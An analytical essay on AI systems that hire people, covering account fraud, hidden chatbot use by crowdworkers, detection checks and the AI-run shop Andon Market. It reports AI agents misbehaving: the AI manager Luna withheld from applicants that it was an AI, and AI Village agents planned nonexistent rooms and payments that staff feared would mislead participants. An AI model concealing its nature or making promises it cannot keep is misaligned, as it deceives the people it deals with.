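Even a genuine profile may belong to someone other than the person doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* is an undercover investigation of the trade in Outlier accounts. Outlier hires people to train AI models, and its pay follows local wages, so an account registered in Spain or Canada earns much more than one in India or Kenya. Dealers on Facebook and WhatsApp sell accounts from rich countries, and some account holders rent theirs out for a share of the earnings.

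One reporter posed as a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number, calling himself Felix, asked for the reporter's personal details and began opening an Outlier account in the reporter's name. The reporter broke off contact when the company's system required photo ID. Felix claimed to prepare ten such accounts for work every day. In a second test, the reporters advertised for someone to work on an account in exchange for 40 per cent of its earnings. They spoke to six interested people, all from Kenya. One said a Canadian account owner already gave him half.

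By contrast, few buyers wanted a cheap Indian account, because its pay was low. This is some evidence that higher pay attracts impostors as well as honest workers.

Much of the rest is boasting by people selling accounts. Another dealer took $100 from the reporters for an account he never handed over, so there are probably fewer working accounts than advertisements. Outlier also catches some of these accounts, and one organiser complained that it had blocked 40 of his. The company told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, but did not say directly whether it could be certain that the registered person does the work.

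Some of these hidden workers may be good at the job. A mathematician in Nairobi using an Italian account can correct an AI's algebra as well as an Italian could, so Outlier gets usable work even though the wrong person did it. But the well survey depends on where the worker is, so a false location makes the results useless.

Sharing an account can also ruin a job that started honestly. Suppose a local man accepts the $20, keeps $12 and gives his cousin $8 to make the visit. The trip costs $15, so the cousin would lose $7 by going. The AI is paying enough for an honest visit, but too little of the money reaches the cousin.

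Mehta and Deshkumar found four listings on RentAHuman that sought people to pose as somebody else. One offered $60 an hour to a native English speaker who would represent another person's professional profile in job interviews and in daily contact with colleagues. A related listing attracted 72 applications. Four listings are too few to estimate a rate, but an AI that chooses its visitors by video could interview a well-informed stand-in and then receive reports from someone it has never spoken to.

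### Tests, identity checks and reputation

A requirement screens applicants well if it is harder for fakers to meet than for honest people. Many ordinary requirements are harder for honest people, who may spend an hour on a long form that a faker completes in seconds with a language model.

A written test on how to measure a well has the same weakness, because it also tests knowledge, and a habitual faker may know how to use a tape. A paid trial would be better. The AI could send each applicant to a well whose depth it already knows, making the visit a gold question, one whose answer the principal has in advance. Someone on another continent could pass only by luck or by paying a local to go. Trials for all 70 applicants would cost $1,400, but the AI could give the written test first and send only the 28 who pass, for $560.

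The trial shows who can get to a well. A faker who lives nearby can honestly measure the well used in the trial and then invent the later reports. The trial also can't test the farmer's forecast, because the AI has no answer to compare it with. Checking whether someone has the expertise he claims takes a different kind of questioning.

Adding more tests may achieve less than expected. If a second test has the same success rates as the first and fakers' results on the two are unrelated, the fakers' share of those who pass drops from 36 to 11 per cent. But the ten fakers who passed the first test may also be able to pass the second. In that case the second test removes only honest applicants, and the fakers' share rises to 38 per cent.

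Identity checks are most useful against people who hold several profiles or return under a new name after a ban. They establish whose documents opened an account, but the trade in Outlier accounts shows that someone else may be using it. They also scare off honest applicants, because an unknown AI that asks for a driving licence looks like a fake recruiter collecting them. A marketplace that people already trust is better placed to ask for identification. The AI would still have to confirm who made each visit, so the proof it requires for the job would need to include the worker's identity.

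A good record is better evidence of honesty, provided that earlier employers could recognise a fake. In the earlier example, catching half of all fakes cut the fakers' share from half to 6 per cent over four visits. If the AI catches none, as may happen with invented conversations, fakers remain half of the workers however many visits they make, and their records look as good as everyone else's. Anyone who buys an account also acquires the seller's record. One expert told AlgorithmWatch that people in South America sometimes sell valuable accounts to pay off debts. A new marketplace may have hardly any records to consult.

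Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as ways markets cope with lemons. An AI principal can use some of these by hiring an established survey firm, which has a reputation to lose. However, the firm will charge more than $20 a visit and must find honest visitors itself.

The AI could also contact people it chooses, such as the district's licensed well drillers, instead of waiting for applicants. Most might ignore a message from an unknown AI, but habitual fakers on other continents could not add themselves to the list. The drillers would also know far more about failing wells than a passing stranger. However, they make their living by drilling new wells, so the AI should expect them to be pessimistic about existing ones.

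## How often do online workers secretly hand the work to a language model?

Estimates of model use by online workers run from 1 per cent to more than 80 per cent. Part of the spread is real, because model use is much more common on some marketplaces than on others. The rest comes from what researchers counted. Some measured a single task that a language model does well, while others looked at everything a worker submitted over several years. Many counted any help from a model, whether or not the client had forbidden it, so the figures don't all measure cheating.

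### The first estimates

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, and received 46 distinct summaries. To identify those written by a model, they trained a classifier on 320 ChatGPT summaries and 128 that people had written for a similar job before ChatGPT existed. The classifier was right 99 per cent of the time in tests, whereas the commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

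The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46 per cent, more likely than not to be written by a model. With a stricter threshold of 98 per cent likelihood, the figure fell to 33 per cent. Veselovsky and colleagues then compared the stricter results with the workers' keystrokes, which the classifier had not used. Workers had typed five of the summaries in full, and the classifier attributed none of these to a model. Pasting alone was weak evidence of model use, since many workers had pasted passages of the abstract. But 13 pasted summaries shared little text with the abstract, and the classifier attributed ten of them to a model.

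A larger study followed in July 2023 on Prolific, a marketplace built for academic research. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a model for the same task. They then tested nine versions of the task on 720 workers. With no obstacles, the estimate was 27.6 per cent. Directly asking workers not to use a model lowered it only to 24.0 per cent. Combining that request with either disabling copy and paste or showing the abstract as a picture lowered it to about 16 per cent.

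Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was less useful. Thirty-one had finished impossibly fast or pasted in fragments of ChatGPT's web page, which showed that they had used one, but only 11 of them admitted it.

Both studies used summarizing because it is tedious for people and easy for a model. A third is therefore a fair guess at the rate in 2023 for tasks that workers were strongly tempted to hand to a model, but not for online work in general.

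### Prolific and Mechanical Turk in 2025

In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin studied a more ordinary job, a survey about drones and privacy. In July and August 2025 they recruited 250 Americans, all with approval rates above 98 per cent, in five groups of about 50. The basic survey took five minutes and paid $1.25. One group on Prolific and one on Mechanical Turk took it unchanged. A second Prolific group took a ten-minute version for $2.50, and a third took the basic survey after a page asking them not to use AI. A second Mechanical Turk group took the basic survey on pages that blocked copying and pasting.

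Software on the survey pages recorded keystrokes and whatever people copied or pasted. A single paste is weak evidence of model use. In a pilot reported in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla and colleagues, 2025), 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something, and some may have had innocent reasons. Xu and Malkin therefore flagged people who either copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, or pasted at least once for every open-ended question. They also flagged anyone who admitted using a model. One participant pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT", a pop-up label from ChatGPT's page, and deleted them before submitting.

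These rules flagged 8 per cent of the basic Prolific group and 83.7 per cent of the basic Mechanical Turk group. The gap remains even if some people admitted to using AI only because they were clicking at random. Nineteen of the 49 Mechanical Turk workers said they had used a model, but the copying and pasting rules also flagged 17 of them, so the figure would still be 80 per cent without the admissions. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, so some of the accounts may have belonged to the same people.

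The rules flagged 2 per cent of participants in the longer Prolific survey and nobody in the group that Xu and Malkin had asked to abstain. In groups of 50, these differences amount to three or four people and could easily be chance.

Blocking copy and paste removed the main evidence of model use, so Xu and Malkin checked that group's answers by hand and estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of the workers had still used a model. In the same group, 13.7 per cent sent no keystroke data, probably because they had tampered with the recording software, and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Partly for this reason, Xu and Malkin advise researchers to keep allowing pasting. An AI principal might still prefer to block it, because it can recognise and discard an answer like "traffic jam", whereas a fluent answer from a chatbot could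 stay in the data.

Xu and Malkin never saw anybody use a chatbot, so they could not check their flags against known cases. Two people read the answers and judged which came from a model. The flags agreed with four-fifths of their suspicions, but the readers could also be wrong. The effect of model use on answers is also hard to learn from this survey. The flagged group did worse on a simple reading question (67 per cent correct, against 91), but that may be a difference between the marketplaces, since 41 of the 46 people flagged were on Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others were on Prolific.

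### What workers asked ChatGPT

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, avoided most of this guesswork by reading workers' chats. They asked Prolific workers who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study to share their Prolific records too. They then matched the times to see what 408 workers had asked ChatGPT while working on 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They used a language model to classify which exchanges had contributed to an answer. On a sample of 100 submissions, it agreed with a human reader 88 per cent of the time.

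ChatGPT had contributed to 1 per cent of submissions, and that share did not detectably rise over more than three years. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used it at least once, 21 people accounted for 64 per cent of the cases. Without those 21 people, the rate would have been 0.4 per cent.

This is much lower than most earlier figures, even for the same marketplace. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) examined keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9 per cent had submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. Both results may be right, because Asher and colleagues counted people in three studies, while Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions to more than 127,000 studies, presumably including many quick tasks for which using a chatbot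 would take more effort than it saved.

The 1 per cent figure could be too low, because three-quarters of the donors also used other chatbots, whose records Sehgal and colleagues didn't have, and because people willing to share their chats may have less to hide. Workers who declined to share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, which is some reassurance on the second point. The figure could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because every donor used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with 63 per cent of workers in a separate survey.

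Self-reported AI use varies too widely between surveys to show how common the practice is. In Sehgal and colleagues' survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11 per cent of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a job there. The estimate was 14 per cent with a method that concealed individual answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a survey in which 34 per cent of participants said they had used a model for open-ended questions.

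An AI principal should not assume a rate of 1 per cent for the well survey, because explaining how a farmer can tell that a well is failing takes a paragraph of prose. That makes the task more like the 2023 summaries than a page of tick-boxes. Sehgal and colleagues also found that workers used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid submissions. If that pattern extends beyond Prolific, paid experts and the contractors who train AI models may use it more than survey takers do. But an expert may have a reputation to protect, and none of these studies measured either group.

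The low rate on Prolific doesn't seem to come from fear of losing pay. Clients paid for 99.6 per cent of assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones, including all 60 where the instructions had explicitly forbidden AI. If each of those 60 had faced more than a 5 per cent chance of rejection, it would have been improbable for all of them to be paid. Checks this weak would hardly deter the calculating visitor described earlier, so most Prolific workers evidently did their own work for some other reason, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough or because they thought it was right.

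### Surveys with nobody there

Westwood warned about software that completes whole surveys by itself, which goes further than a worker consulting a chatbot. His synthetic respondent passed 99.8 per cent of attention checks in 6,000 trials, according to CloudResearch, an online research company.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that passing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a marketplace that tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. They also complained that Westwood had withheld his code, so nobody could check his central claims. One of them works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

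Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, has since cited a comparison in which the company's researchers recruited 5,200 participants across ten platforms. Outside Mechanical Turk, they detected AI agents in at most 1 per cent of responses on each type of platform. The responses they caught looked like those of old-fashioned scripted bots, whereas real AI agents that the researchers ran through the survey scored at or above the human average on nearly every measure of quality. Bradley takes this mismatch as a sign that few such agents are at work. But agents that score this well could also have evaded detection, so the result depends on how reliably the more specialised checks detect them.

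One such check comes from *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory, and finds high data quality on some platforms but not on others. In the check, a short video shows four numbers one after another, and the respondent types them. An agent that can follow a video may pass. The check also doesn't show who wrote the next answer, because somebody can watch the video, type the numbers and then paste in a paragraph from a chatbot.

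Celebi and colleagues pair it with checks on how the answer was typed. Their companion site, Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub*, counts an answer as typed only if the respondent pasted nothing and the text never grew by more than 50 characters without matching keystrokes. A further check is whether the median gap between keystrokes exceeds 75 milliseconds, since steady typing faster than that suggests software.

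These checks would be less reliable in the well survey. Xu and Malkin doubted that anyone would retype a chatbot's answer by hand, because it would take as long as answering the question. But a visitor who retypes an invented interview saves two hours of travel. An honest visitor who dictates his notes into a phone might also fail the checks, because whole phrases appear at once. The AI principal also needs its own web form to record how the text was entered, since a message sent through a marketplace normally shows only the finished text.

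Commercial agents provide some protection by refusing to take surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three of them to fill out their drone survey. Google's Gemini refused in all 90 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude refused in all 30 attempts where the survey asked for human answers. Telling Claude and Perplexity to avoid detection made them less likely to finish. A purpose-built agent like Westwood's might not refuse.

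### When an AI buys back its own opinion

Researchers object to workers secretly using a language model because they want to know what people think. An AI principal also objects because it can already produce a model's answers itself.

Suppose the AI is 60 per cent confident that wells on the eastern side of the district will fail first. It sends five visitors to interview one farmer each, and all five report that the eastern wells will fail first. How much this should raise the AI's confidence depends on where the five answers came from.

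A reply's strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the reply is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a farmer has an 80 per cent chance of naming the eastern wells when that answer is right and a 20 per cent chance when it is wrong, the ratio is 4. To update its confidence in the claim, the AI converts that confidence to odds (60 per cent is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5) and multiplies the odds by the ratio for each independent piece of evidence.

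| Where the five replies came from | New odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five farmers who judged independently | 1.5 × 4⁵ = 1,536 | 99.9% |
| One outside model, also with a ratio of 4 | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 86% |
| The AI principal's own model | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 60% |

If all five visitors consult the same outside model, their replies give the AI only one piece of evidence. If they consult the AI's own model, the replies give it none, because it could have predicted them whether or not the eastern wells were in danger. If it still treats the replies as five farmers' opinions, it will be 99.9 per cent sure of something that is false 40 per cent of the time.

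The AI usually won't know which row of the table applies, but it can make up for scattered copying by paying for more visits. If each visitor independently has a 30 per cent chance of handing in the AI's own view, the probability that a visitor names the eastern wells is 86 per cent when that is right and 44 per cent when it is wrong. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 4 to just under 2, but five such replies still raise the AI's confidence to about 98 per cent. Eleven would be as good as five that were certain to be honest.

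A small chance that all the replies come from one source does more damage. One person might control every account, for example, and paste in the AI's own view each time. If the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of this, and otherwise trusts the visitors, five matching replies should raise its confidence only to about 86 per cent, no more than one reply from an honest visitor would. More matching replies should eventually lower its confidence. Farmers in this example are wrong a fifth of the time, so 20 honest visitors would hardly ever return the same answer. Twenty identical answers therefore suggest a single author, and the AI should be only 62 per cent confident.

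Honest replies may not be fully independent either, since neighbouring farmers talk to each other. The AI can reduce this problem by choosing farms that are far apart, but distance doesn't help if the visitors all ask the same chatbot.

Similar wording across answers is one clue that they share an origin. The summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues attributed to a model scored 46 per cent on a measure of similarity, against 27 per cent for the rest, and the answers Xu and Malkin flagged were also more alike than the others. Single answers are less informative. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, warns that an answer shaped by a model can look human while containing the model's systematic distortions. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* finds traces of AI use in patterns across all of a person's answers, which an AI principal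 can examine with little effort.

Xu and Malkin suggest generating a range of model answers to the same question and comparing the workers' replies with them. The AI principal can generate these for a few cents before it hires anybody. However, if the models are right about the eastern wells, honest visitors will agree with them and look suspicious. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared conclusions. If three reports mention a layer of clay that the district doesn't have, the visitors probably got it from a model rather than from farmers. The AI can also adjust what it pays for answers that a model could have supplied (see the later section on payment rules).

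### When a model's help improves the answer

Workers who use a model often hand in better work, so a client who only wants a good summary may have no reason to care who wrote it. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries they attributed to a model kept 40 per cent of the abstract's essential keywords, against 31 per cent for those they attributed to people. Asking workers directly not to use a model made the human summaries keep slightly fewer of these keywords. In Asher and colleagues' studies, participants who outsourced their answers outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

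These gains came on tasks where the participant's screen showed everything needed for a good answer, or the model had learned it in training. Neither source would include the depth of a particular well or what its owner said on Tuesday. A model can make a report of such facts more fluent but not more accurate. If a model can produce the answer, the AI principal can query one itself for much less than $20.

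A visitor who has been to the farm may still have good reason to use a model, such as to translate the farmer's words or tidy his own notes. Xu and Malkin mention interviews with 17 online participants who said they used models to polish answers, not to create them. If all model use were banned, such a visitor would have to break the rule or write a worse report.

But polishing may remove what the AI is paying for. Stanford's business school describes research that compared model-written survey answers with answers people gave before ChatGPT. The human answers tended to use more concrete language. The farmer's remark that the water "tastes tired" might come back as a sentence about declining water quality. The AI principal would do better to ask for the farmer's own words, in his own language, and translate and tidy them itself.

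## How do people treat an AI employer, and how well does it manage them?

Most workers on Prolific did their own work even though they risked little by cheating. An AI principal benefits from this honesty only if people are also honest when their employer is a machine.

A small change to the condition for honest work takes account of this. Let g be the discomfort of cheating, measured in dollars. A faker feels it whether or not the AI catches him, so honest work now pays at least as well when

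p(w + V) ≥ c − f − g

In the well survey, faking a visit saves the visitor $10, because the trip costs him $15 and faking it takes $5 worth of effort, but he loses his $20 fee if he is caught. If cheating a person bothers him as much as losing $4 would, a human employer has to catch 30 per cent of fakes to deter him. An AI has to catch 45 per cent if cheating a machine bothers him only as much as losing $1.

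### How people treat machines in games

Experiments with money at stake have often found that people cooperate less with machines than with each other, a pattern researchers call the machine penalty. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested whether agents built on language models could avoid it. Their 1,152 participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by defecting while the other cooperates. Partners exchanged two rounds of messages before choosing. Participants had a new partner for each game, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

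Some participants played with other people and the rest with one of three kinds of AI agent, and they all knew whether their partner was a machine. Selfish agents pursued their own payoff, while cooperative agents tried to help their partner. Fair agents balanced the two but gave slightly more weight to their own payoff.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated much less with the selfish agents than with other people, and about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative ones. Participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than people, so distrust doesn't explain this. When they guessed how other participants would treat a cooperative agent, some expected them to return its kindness and others expected them to exploit it.

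Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve relating people's cooperation to how often the agents broke their promises. On this curve, cooperation is about 32 per cent with agents that never break a promise, 37 per cent with agents that break nearly a fifth of them, and 16 or 17 per cent with agents that break almost all of them. The agents also differed in many other ways, including what they said and what they were trying to achieve, so the small rise at the start doesn't show that an AI employer should occasionally cheat its workers.

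A more plausible lesson is that people take advantage of a partner who tolerates anything. An AI principal that pays for every report and accepts every excuse behaves like the cooperative agents, and may be exploited more than one that sometimes refuses. But participants treated even the fair agents slightly worse than they treated each other. Those who had promised to cooperate generally broke their word more often with agents than with people.

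The game resembles the well survey only loosely, since either player could hurt the other and each round lasted only minutes. It can't show how hard people work for an AI over several months. A report by Jayani describes a more ordinary workplace, a marketing agency where software answered staff questions and tracked their progress. Rauma, the agency's head, said the software had made employees more productive and reduced his own stress. He and 26 of his 83 employees took part in a study by the software's maker and university researchers. His impression is weak evidence about effort, and the employees still had a human boss.

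### Workers who don't know that the employer is an AI

The machine penalty depends partly on people knowing that they are dealing with a machine. Wang and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which hiding this reduced the penalty. But in their own study, the main results stayed the same when they didn't tell participants what the partner was. Participants may therefore have been reacting to the agents' behavior as much as to the fact that they were machines.

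An AI that hires people has another reason not to disclose that it is an AI, since doing so could put off applicants. Luna, an AI agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, didn't mention it in its job advertisements because "it would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants", according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna may have been right, since careful applicants are the most likely to avoid an odd offer.

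Luna admitted to being an AI when an applicant asked why its camera was off. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) that many applicants never asked and remained convinced they were talking to a person. Some of the goodwill toward an AI employer may therefore come from workers who think it is human, and may not last once they learn the truth. On RentAHuman, a worker could instead mistake a human employer for an AI, since people post most of the listings.

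### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

Andon Market, a shop run by an AI agent called Luna, is the best-documented case of an AI managing people. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, rented the premises and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna, which is built on Anthropic's Claude models, had to open a shop and make a profit. The shop opened on 1 April 2026.

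Most of what outsiders know about the shop comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from the publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. But Andon Labs' account of its AI manager is unflattering.

Luna hired quickly. About a hundred people answered its advertisements, and it interviewed around 20 of them in calls of 5 to 15 minutes, offering some a job after a single call. Vedomosti reported that Luna did most of the talking. Luna did apply some standard, since it turned down computer science students who had no retail experience, but a short call in which the employer does most of the talking reveals little about whether an applicant will turn up on time.

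Luna also wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. This is a sensible contract because the penalties are graded and the shop can observe lateness. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. If his late arrivals were spread evenly, the third came at around his fourth shift.

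Luna gave no warning at that point, because the handbook had dropped out of its working memory. In messages quoted in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, the employee wrote that he would arrive at 10:45, and Luna replied that it was "no problem at all" and that the shop was always quiet at that hour. He clocked in at 11:08. On a Sunday when he was working alone, he opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's article on the case.

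The word "unexcused" may have weakened the rule even when Luna remembered it, because the count never reaches three if the manager excuses each late arrival as it happens.

Staff at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning. A staff member then said that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, and asked Luna to consider whether he was "really the right fit" (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026). Luna went back over the record, which also included ignored instructions and personal purchases on the company card, and recommended dismissal. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

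Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner. He also admitted that his staff's question was leading, the Russian magazine Profile reported in *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*. The case is therefore poor evidence that an AI will dismiss people on its own initiative, and better evidence that it won't, since Luna had months to act and did so only after several prompts.

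Reports differ on whether Luna had warned the employee before this. The Next Web describes months of progressive warnings and extra training, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* gives a similar account. Mint reports that Luna excused every late arrival and gave no warning. Luna's own message supports Mint's account, since in it Luna argued against dismissal because there was "no prior formal step on file". The most likely explanation is that Andon's staff had spoken to the employee in person and Luna had no record of it.

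If so, Luna changed its recommendation partly because of conversations it had not witnessed and could not check. The shop had cameras and a clock, but Luna relied on a person's account of those conversations.

### What the employees thought

An employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about Luna's failure to make money than about the dismissal. Felix Carson, who also spoke to the press about working in the shop, called having an AI boss disgusting and said he was there because he needed a job. He agreed that a human would probably have dismissed his colleague earlier.

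These comments don't show whether anyone worked less hard for Luna than for a person. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so they have a human employer as well as an AI manager. A stranger who measures wells for an AI doesn't have that security or the same reason to behave.

Ynetnews reports that Petersson blamed the shop's losses on Luna's leniency and poor business sense. The balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. But rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over that period. If the rent came out of Luna's account, it would explain nearly the whole fall, and leniency towards one employee can have contributed very little.

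### Seven models on firing and hiring

Andon Labs then asked seven AI models to make the same dismissal decision, three times each. TechFeed reports that four of the seven recommended dismissal every time, and that more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20 per cent of runs.

Three runs per model are too few to rank the models closely. A model that recommended dismissal half the time would still recommend it in all three runs in one test out of eight. The comparison also measures how a model judges a case that people bring to it, whereas Luna's main failure was that it never opened the case.

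The models were less selective about hiring. Luna was looking for a replacement, and one applicant's record had several warning signs, including frequent job changes. The models recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 runs, and they treated the job changes as a sign of broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the previous employee, they asked to check references first in 18 of the 21 runs.

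Luna then failed to reach any of the referees. It still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them, as did 17 of the 21 runs. The applicant missed out on the job only because Andon Labs required at least one referee to confirm the references.

The sequence shows a risk for an AI that relies on screening. Asking for a reference does not keep out bad applicants if the employer ignores the result. If 80 per cent of fakers failed an AI's test, but the AI hired 17 out of every 21 people who failed, the test would keep out only about 15 per cent of fakers.

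### Seeing a breach and acting on it

How well an employer deters cheating depends on the chance that a breach is punished, which is the chance that the AI notices it multiplied by the chance that it then acts. An employer that notices every breach but punishes one in ten deters no better than one that notices one in ten and punishes them all. Luna could see when people clocked in, so it noticed nearly every breach, but it almost never acted on them.

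The case of the employee who lost his job fits a wider pattern. According to TechFeed's description of an earlier Andon Labs post, Luna and Mona (the AI manager of a café in Stockholm) approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also agreed to a week of seven consecutive shifts, which may have broken California labour law, so agreeing to requests did not always protect the staff.

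Luna did no better on one later occasion, when it was running on a different model, Claude Fable 5. In July, an employee said he would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late without further word. Luna logged the delay as "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

Luna could be strict about a single dramatic event. When an employee working alone wrote that he was going out, Luna replied "STOP, please do not leave", checked the front-door camera and recorded a significant performance issue. The tone may have been sharper because dismissal was already under discussion, but Luna also needed no memory of earlier shifts to recognize the problem. Lateness becomes serious through repetition, so a manager that judges each message separately can find every excuse reasonable and never notice that there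 have been 17.

Forgetting also weakens the promise of future work as a deterrent to cheating, because a worker's reputation suffers only if the employer remembers what he did. A worker who cheats an employer that forgets can seek more work from it under the same username.

### Understanding incentives and enforcing them

Luna's behaviour doesn't come from an inability to understand incentives. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this by putting models in the position of the hired party. In one version of the game, an agent can keep a reward of 0.35 for itself. Alternatively, it can give that up and pay a cost k to uncover a hidden hazard that would lead its partner into a bad choice. Uncovering the hazard produces a team success worth 1 in total, of which the agent receives a share α. It therefore gains by helping when

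α > 0.35 + k

When k is 0.10, an agent that receives less than 45 per cent of the benefit earns more by leaving the hazard hidden, even though the team loses. The well visitor has the same incentive.

GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly at this boundary, from never paying to uncover the hazard just below it to always paying just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 also identified the better-paid option every time, but they didn't always choose it. When helping cost more than it earned, Opus still helped in 46 per cent of decisions and Fable in 98 per cent. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

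These models made Luna's decisions. Luna was running on Opus 4.8 when it recommended dismissal, according to an Andon Labs post reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, though The Next Web names an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was running on Fable 5 when it excused the 91-minute delay. A model can therefore correctly work out when a worker will be tempted to cheat and still run a shop where workers face no consequences for being late.

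A model that selects strict contract terms in an experiment may not enforce them later, because the two tasks demand different things. In Malenfant's game, the prompt sets out the payoffs and requires an immediate decision. Choosing a contract is similar, because somebody has raised the question and all the relevant facts are available. Enforcing a contract means remembering it for months, noticing when a routine message bears on it, and doing something unpleasant that nobody has asked for.

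A short program could fix some of this by counting late arrivals and sending the warning after the third, without lapses or leniency. The rule about references likewise took the decision out of the model's hands. But a program that can't accept a good excuse will punish some honest workers. An AI could reduce this problem by allowing appeals, provided it didn't grant all of them.

The remedy works for lateness because a clock records it. In the well survey, no record would show that a visitor had invented his conversation with the farmer, so the program would have nothing to count. Luna's enforcement problem was easier because it had cameras, clock-in times and colleagues on site, but it still needed people to tell it what to do. Better memory might solve Luna's problem but not help an AI that has to judge reports from places it can't see.

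### When the instructions are wrong

An AI principal can also waste honest people's work by asking for the wrong thing. AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue shared goals in public, gave a group of agents two weeks to design and run an experiment on human subjects. The group included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old models. Each agent had its own computer and internet access.

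The agents decided to study how far people trust an AI's recommendations. Their design had 18 conditions, and they calculated that they needed 126 participants, seven for each condition. Tekofsky writes in *Research Robots* that one agent planned sessions in rooms that didn't exist, with human experimenters and payments that the agents had no money to make. Staff intervened because they feared the agents would mislead people with promises of money, confidentiality and ethical review.

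The agents struggled to recruit participants. They couldn't pass CAPTCHAs, and many of the email addresses they wrote to were invented. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* adds that emails to more than 25 professors got almost no responses, though another language model summarised this timeline and it may contain errors. A human helper posted the invitation to one of the eight Discord groups the agents had chosen, then ran into membership restrictions.

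The survey was completed by 39 people. The agents did not discover until they analysed the answers that they had never assigned anyone to a condition. The form asked for the last digit of each participant's year of birth, which was supposed to determine the assignment, but the agents never used it. Everyone had answered the same survey, so there were no groups to compare. Even a full 126 honest and careful responses would not have made a comparison possible.

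The agents had run a pilot with themselves as the test subjects. Opus 4.1 tried to calculate statistics from three responses and concluded that the sample was biased because everyone in it was young and had declined to state a gender. If it had tried to compare two conditions instead, it would have found the mistake before recruiting anyone.

The same thing could happen in the well survey. Suppose the survey is meant to find out whether deep wells survive a dry summer better than shallow ones, but the AI's form has a field for the depth of the water and none for the depth of the well. A hundred honest visitors would fill it in correctly, and the AI would have spent $2,000 without getting the answer. Sending two visitors first and trying the whole analysis on their reports would reveal the missing field and cost $40.

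Vague instructions can also make honest workers look dishonest. If the form doesn't specify where to measure from, some visitors will start at ground level and others at the rim of the well, which may be a metre higher. Their figures will differ from each other and from those of any second visit. An AI that treats such differences as a sign of fabrication will reject good reports, which raises e, the rate of wrongful rejection.

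Staff who know the job can correct some bad instructions. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the Stockholm café, which has no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, she suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. They later set up a "Hall of Shame" for her odder purchases, according to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

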